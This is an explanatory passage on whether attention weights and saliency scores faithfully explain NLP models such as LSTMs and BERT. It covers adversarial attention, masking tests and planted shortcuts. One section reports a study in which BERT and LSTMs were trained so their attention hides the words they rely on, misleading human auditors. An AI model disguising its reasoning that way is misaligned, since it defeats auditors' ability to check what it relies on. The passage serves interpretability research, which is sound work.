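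The adversary in the last column is a second LSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On IMDb, one adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, and its attention differed from the original by 0.405 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). But the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found by searching text by text, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple model.

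An adversary doesn't settle whether attention is faithful, either, because it is a different model with different parameters and may reach the same predictions in a different way. Each model's attention could then accurately explain that model's own predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind people want, plausible or faithful, and they advise against treating it as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction.

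### Context mixing in simpler models

Serrano and Smith found that attention became less informative as the hidden vectors contained more context. In models that attend to individual words, they compared a recurrent encoder, an encoder limited to two neighbours on each side, and no encoder at all. The less context the vectors contained, the fewer vectors they had to remove to change the predicted label. With no encoder, attention ranked the vectors about as well as the gradient did, or better.

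*How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* (Amini and Kosseim, 2022) measured this effect with an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. Its score is the change in the predictions divided by the change in the attention weights, with both scaled from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means very different attention gave almost the same predictions. On IMDb, the score was 0.08 for an LSTM and 0.38 for a model that processes each word separately.

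They also made artificial reviews in which they controlled how many words carried sentiment and filled the rest with "something". With one informative word per review, the scores were 0.03 for the LSTM and 0.82 for the word-by-word model. When every word was informative, both scores were practically zero, because attention could move to any other word without losing information. A low score can therefore result from redundancy in the text as well as from mixing in the model.

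The higher scores don't mean that an adversary could keep the predictions and change the attention only slightly. On IMDb, the word-by-word adversary changed its attention almost completely, but its F1 score fell to 0.16. Its training weighted copying the predictions and changing the attention equally, and the large change in attention evidently came at the expense of copying the predictions.

### Training BERT to hide the words it uses

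None of these tests used BERT. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did, along with LSTMs and simpler models. They chose tasks in which certain words are essential for high accuracy, then trained the models to give those words almost no attention. For BERT, they added this penalty to the training loss:

R = −(λ/H) Σₕ log(1 − aₕ)

Here H is the number of heads, aₕ is the share of head h's attention from [CLS] that goes to the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A head adds 0 to the sum if none of this attention goes to the chosen words, and 4.6 if 99% of it does. The table gives results for BERT-base with λ = 0.1.

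| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy if the text lacks them | Normal training: accuracy | Normal training: attention to the words | With the penalty: accuracy | With the penalty: attention to the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender of a person in Wikipedia | Gender words | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
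| Film review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
| Admission based on a reference letter | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | under 0.1% |

The film reviews are the clearest case because the added sentence has nothing to do with the film, so a model can beat guessing only by using the review. BERT got 90.9% right, even though it would seem from an attention map to have ignored the review.

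In an ordinary BERT, the easiest way to do this is to copy information from the hidden words to their neighbours and collect it there. Pruthi and colleagues had even blocked this route by letting the hidden words attend only to one another, and the remaining words only to one another, so that only [CLS] could draw on both groups.

They traced how the simpler models did this. An LSTM passes the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, and it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases when they set the attention weights on the gender words to zero. A model without context can't pass information between words, so training made the embeddings of the hidden words much longer to compensate for their tiny weights. This is the reverse of BERT's attention to [SEP], where a large weight multiplies a short vector. How BERT did it is less clear. If the penalty didn't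 cover the early layers, [CLS] could have collected the information there and kept it through the residual connection.

Pruthi and colleagues also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the LSTM's predictions. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

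This is a strong argument against using attention to audit a model whose training the auditor doesn't control, but weaker evidence about models that nobody has manipulated. In the task on gender in Wikipedia, about 8% of the words indicate gender, and the normally trained BERT gave them 81% of its attention from [CLS], so anyone reading that attention map would have identified the right words.

### What carries over to BERT

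Some LSTM classifiers work well with equal attention weights, but this result doesn't carry over to BERT. Attention in those classifiers is a final step that averages vectors already containing context. In BERT, attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and making the weights equal can ruin a fine-tuned model. Bastings and Filippova similarly mention that equal weights badly damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification.

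BERT also has the problem of mixed context, but its attention weights can't be changed as freely. Each head outputs a vector of many dimensions instead of a single number, so there are fewer ways to change its weights without changing its output.

Attention averages can also fail to explain the behaviour of newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a generative model told not to use a certain word. When the pressure to use the word was high, its mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

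### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that the dispute was about the wrong tool. Researchers wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to answer that question, while attention covers only one step of the computation. Researchers had even judged attention by its agreement with gradients. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers shouldn't use gradients directly if they are good enough to serve as the standard.

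Gradients also take little compute, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention. Attention isn't clearly better even in machine translation, where researchers first used attention maps to match words with their translations. Bastings and Filippova cite a translation study in which saliency methods matched the words better.

Their argument is about developers, and they accept that attention may be useful to other people. In one study they cite, highlights from attention trained on human annotations helped people complete a task faster, which an explanation can do without accurately describing the model.

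They also concede several weaknesses of saliency. Occlusion creates unnatural texts, which is also a problem for any test that judges other methods by removing words. Some saliency methods have also given unreliable results. Even if the scores were perfect, one number per word couldn't fully show why a deep model made its prediction.

The argument gives good reasons to prefer saliency scores to attention weights, but it doesn't show which saliency method to trust, and Bastings and Filippova don't endorse one.

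Some developers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and offers its attention to the case's sentences as a partial explanation. The researchers checked this explanation by removing the sentences with the most attention and measuring how the predictions changed. This check is most useful when the results are compared with those from removing other sentences of similar length, because any large deletion may change a prediction.

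### Masking the highest-scoring words

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency methods on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words. The methods used gradients, changes to the input, or a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, judging film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets.

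One test of faithfulness masks words from the highest score to the lowest, 10% of the text at a time. The drop in the model's performance is measured after each step, and the area under the curve summarises the drops. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when every word is masked. When half the words are masked, accuracy is 60% using one method's ranking and 80% using another's. The drops with none, half and all of the words masked are then 0, 30 and 40 points for the first method and 0, 10 and 40 for the second. Joining these points with straight lines gives average drops of 25 and 15 points, so the first method ranked the important words higher.

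Masking words cumulatively avoids one problem of occlusion. In the two-word model, masking both "warm" and "funny" lowers the output, so a method that gives each of them a score of 0.5 would mask them first and do well. Occlusion gives them the same score as irrelevant words, so it might mask them late.

The test still relies on unnatural texts. BERT's pre-training texts contained mask tokens, but never had most of their words masked. A large drop after the first few words are masked is therefore more convincing than one after most of them are. Atanasova and colleagues also compared each method with random scores, which partly controls for this because a random ranking masks just as many words.

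Faithfulness was one of five properties they measured:

| Property | How the test works |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Mask the highest-scoring words and measure the drop in performance |
| Agreement with people | Compare the scores with the words that annotators marked as important |
| Confidence | Predict the model's confidence from the differences between its scores for each label |
| Consistency between models | Check whether models with similar internal activations get similar scores for the same text |
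| Consistency between texts | Check whether texts with similar activations in one model get similar scores |

Gradient-based methods did best overall across the tasks and the three kinds of model. That makes them a useful default, but the result is not a ranking by faithfulness. A method can agree well with people because it highlights sensible words, even if the model relied on something else. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this and treat agreement as a sign that users will find the scores understandable.

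Measured agreement with people also depends heavily on the dataset. Annotators marked about 10 of 20 words in an average tweet, but only 56 of 835 in an average film review. Scoring words at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of marked words, which is about 0.49 for the tweets and 0.07 for the reviews. An average precision of 0.5 would therefore be barely better than chance on the tweets but far better than chance on the reviews.

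The design of the confidence test may favour some methods. In DecompX, for example, the scores for each label sum to that label's logit. With two labels, the differences between the scores therefore sum to the difference between the logits, which determines the model's confidence exactly. Such a method would pass the test even if it divided the total among the wrong words. Atanasova and colleagues' study is older than DecompX and AttnLRP, so it doesn't rank them.

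### Planting a shortcut

Another way to test a method is to decide in advance which words matter. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes doing this with lexical shortcuts, words that let a model predict the label without understanding the text. For example, a researcher could add the word "zebra" to many positive film reviews in the training data, then check that the trained model labels any review containing "zebra" as positive. A faithful method should give "zebra" one of the highest scores. A method would fail the test if it only highlighted words that seem relevant to a human reader, such as "warm" or "funny".

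This avoids deleting words to judge the scores, and it resembles a real use of saliency. A model that relies on a shortcut can do very well on a standard test set if the shortcut also occurs there, so accuracy alone won't reveal it.

One study compared many settings of four popular saliency methods on BERT and other models. Settings that others had dismissed as inferior were sometimes better at finding shortcuts than settings that others had recommended. Because results depend partly on the settings, a ranking of methods such as integrated gradients and gradient times input needs to specify the settings used for each.

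Settings can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that each word's embedding is a single number, 0.2 for "zebra" (x₁) and 2 for "film" (x₂), and the model computes 5x₁ + x₂.

| Method and setting | "zebra" | "film" | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 5 | 1 | "zebra" |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | "film" |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 | 1 | 2 | "film" |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 1.5 | −6.5 | 0.5 | "zebra" by size, "film" if the sign counts |

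These calculations are all correct. The gradient norm ignores the size of the input, and the two baselines compare the text with different alternatives. The last row also depends on whether the developer ranks the scores by absolute value or keeps their signs. In a real model, the scores alone don't show which choice is best, but testing with a planted word does.

With BERT, the result of gradient times input also depends on which embeddings you use. The method works on the word vectors but gives almost nothing on the full input embeddings.

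Tests with planted shortcuts are limited too, because a word that decides the label by itself is a much simpler case than a review whose sentiment depends on many words and how they combine. A method could find the planted word "zebra" every time and still misjudge how much each word contributes in an ordinary review. The test is best suited to choosing a method for finding shortcuts, and a developer would ideally repeat it with their own model and kind of text.

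### When methods disagree

When no correct answer is known, some researchers judge a new method by how well it agrees with established ones. *Order in the Court* (2021) examines this practice by using Kendall's τ to compare how several methods, including attention-based ones, rank words. Its subtitle calls explainable AI methods "prone to disagreement".

Using τ to test faithfulness is risky because two methods can rank the words differently and both be right if they measure different things, as integrated gradients and occlusion do. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. In the two-word model, gradient times input and occlusion agree perfectly, but neither shows that the two words together determine the output.

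Low values of τ may also come mostly from disagreements about words that don't matter. Every pair of words counts equally, so a disagreement about whether "the" or "of" ranks higher lowers τ as much as one about "warm" and "film". A developer could learn more by comparing only the top few words, or by masking the words two methods disagree on and checking which ones change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace found that in an LSTM, gradients and the effects of leaving out words agree with each other better than either agrees with attention. That is a reason to doubt that attention is informative. But the first two methods both measure how the output responds to the input, so we would expect them to agree better with each other whether or not attention is informative.

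### What a score for a word doesn't show about a head

Even a saliency method that passed all these tests would not show what a particular attention head does. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, when applied to the input words, depend only on how the model's output changes with its input. So two models that compute the same output for every input get the same scores, even if one links objects to their verbs with a head like 8-10 and the other does this in its feed-forward blocks or across twenty heads.

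Suppose BERT has to fill in the masked word in "The chef burned the [MASK]", and a saliency method gives "burned" the highest score. This would be good evidence that the verb affected the prediction, but not that head 8-10 carried the information, since other heads could have copied it to the masked position.

A relevance score for a whole head can show that the head mattered for a prediction, but not whether it selects verbs, nearby words or any word with a similar meaning. A head that reliably tracks direct objects could still score zero on a film review because the label didn't depend on them.

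Bastings and Filippova therefore consider research into the role of attention "perfectly justified", citing as examples the work on specialised heads by Voita and colleagues and by Michel and colleagues. For head 8-10, such research means studying its pattern, contribution and effect directly.
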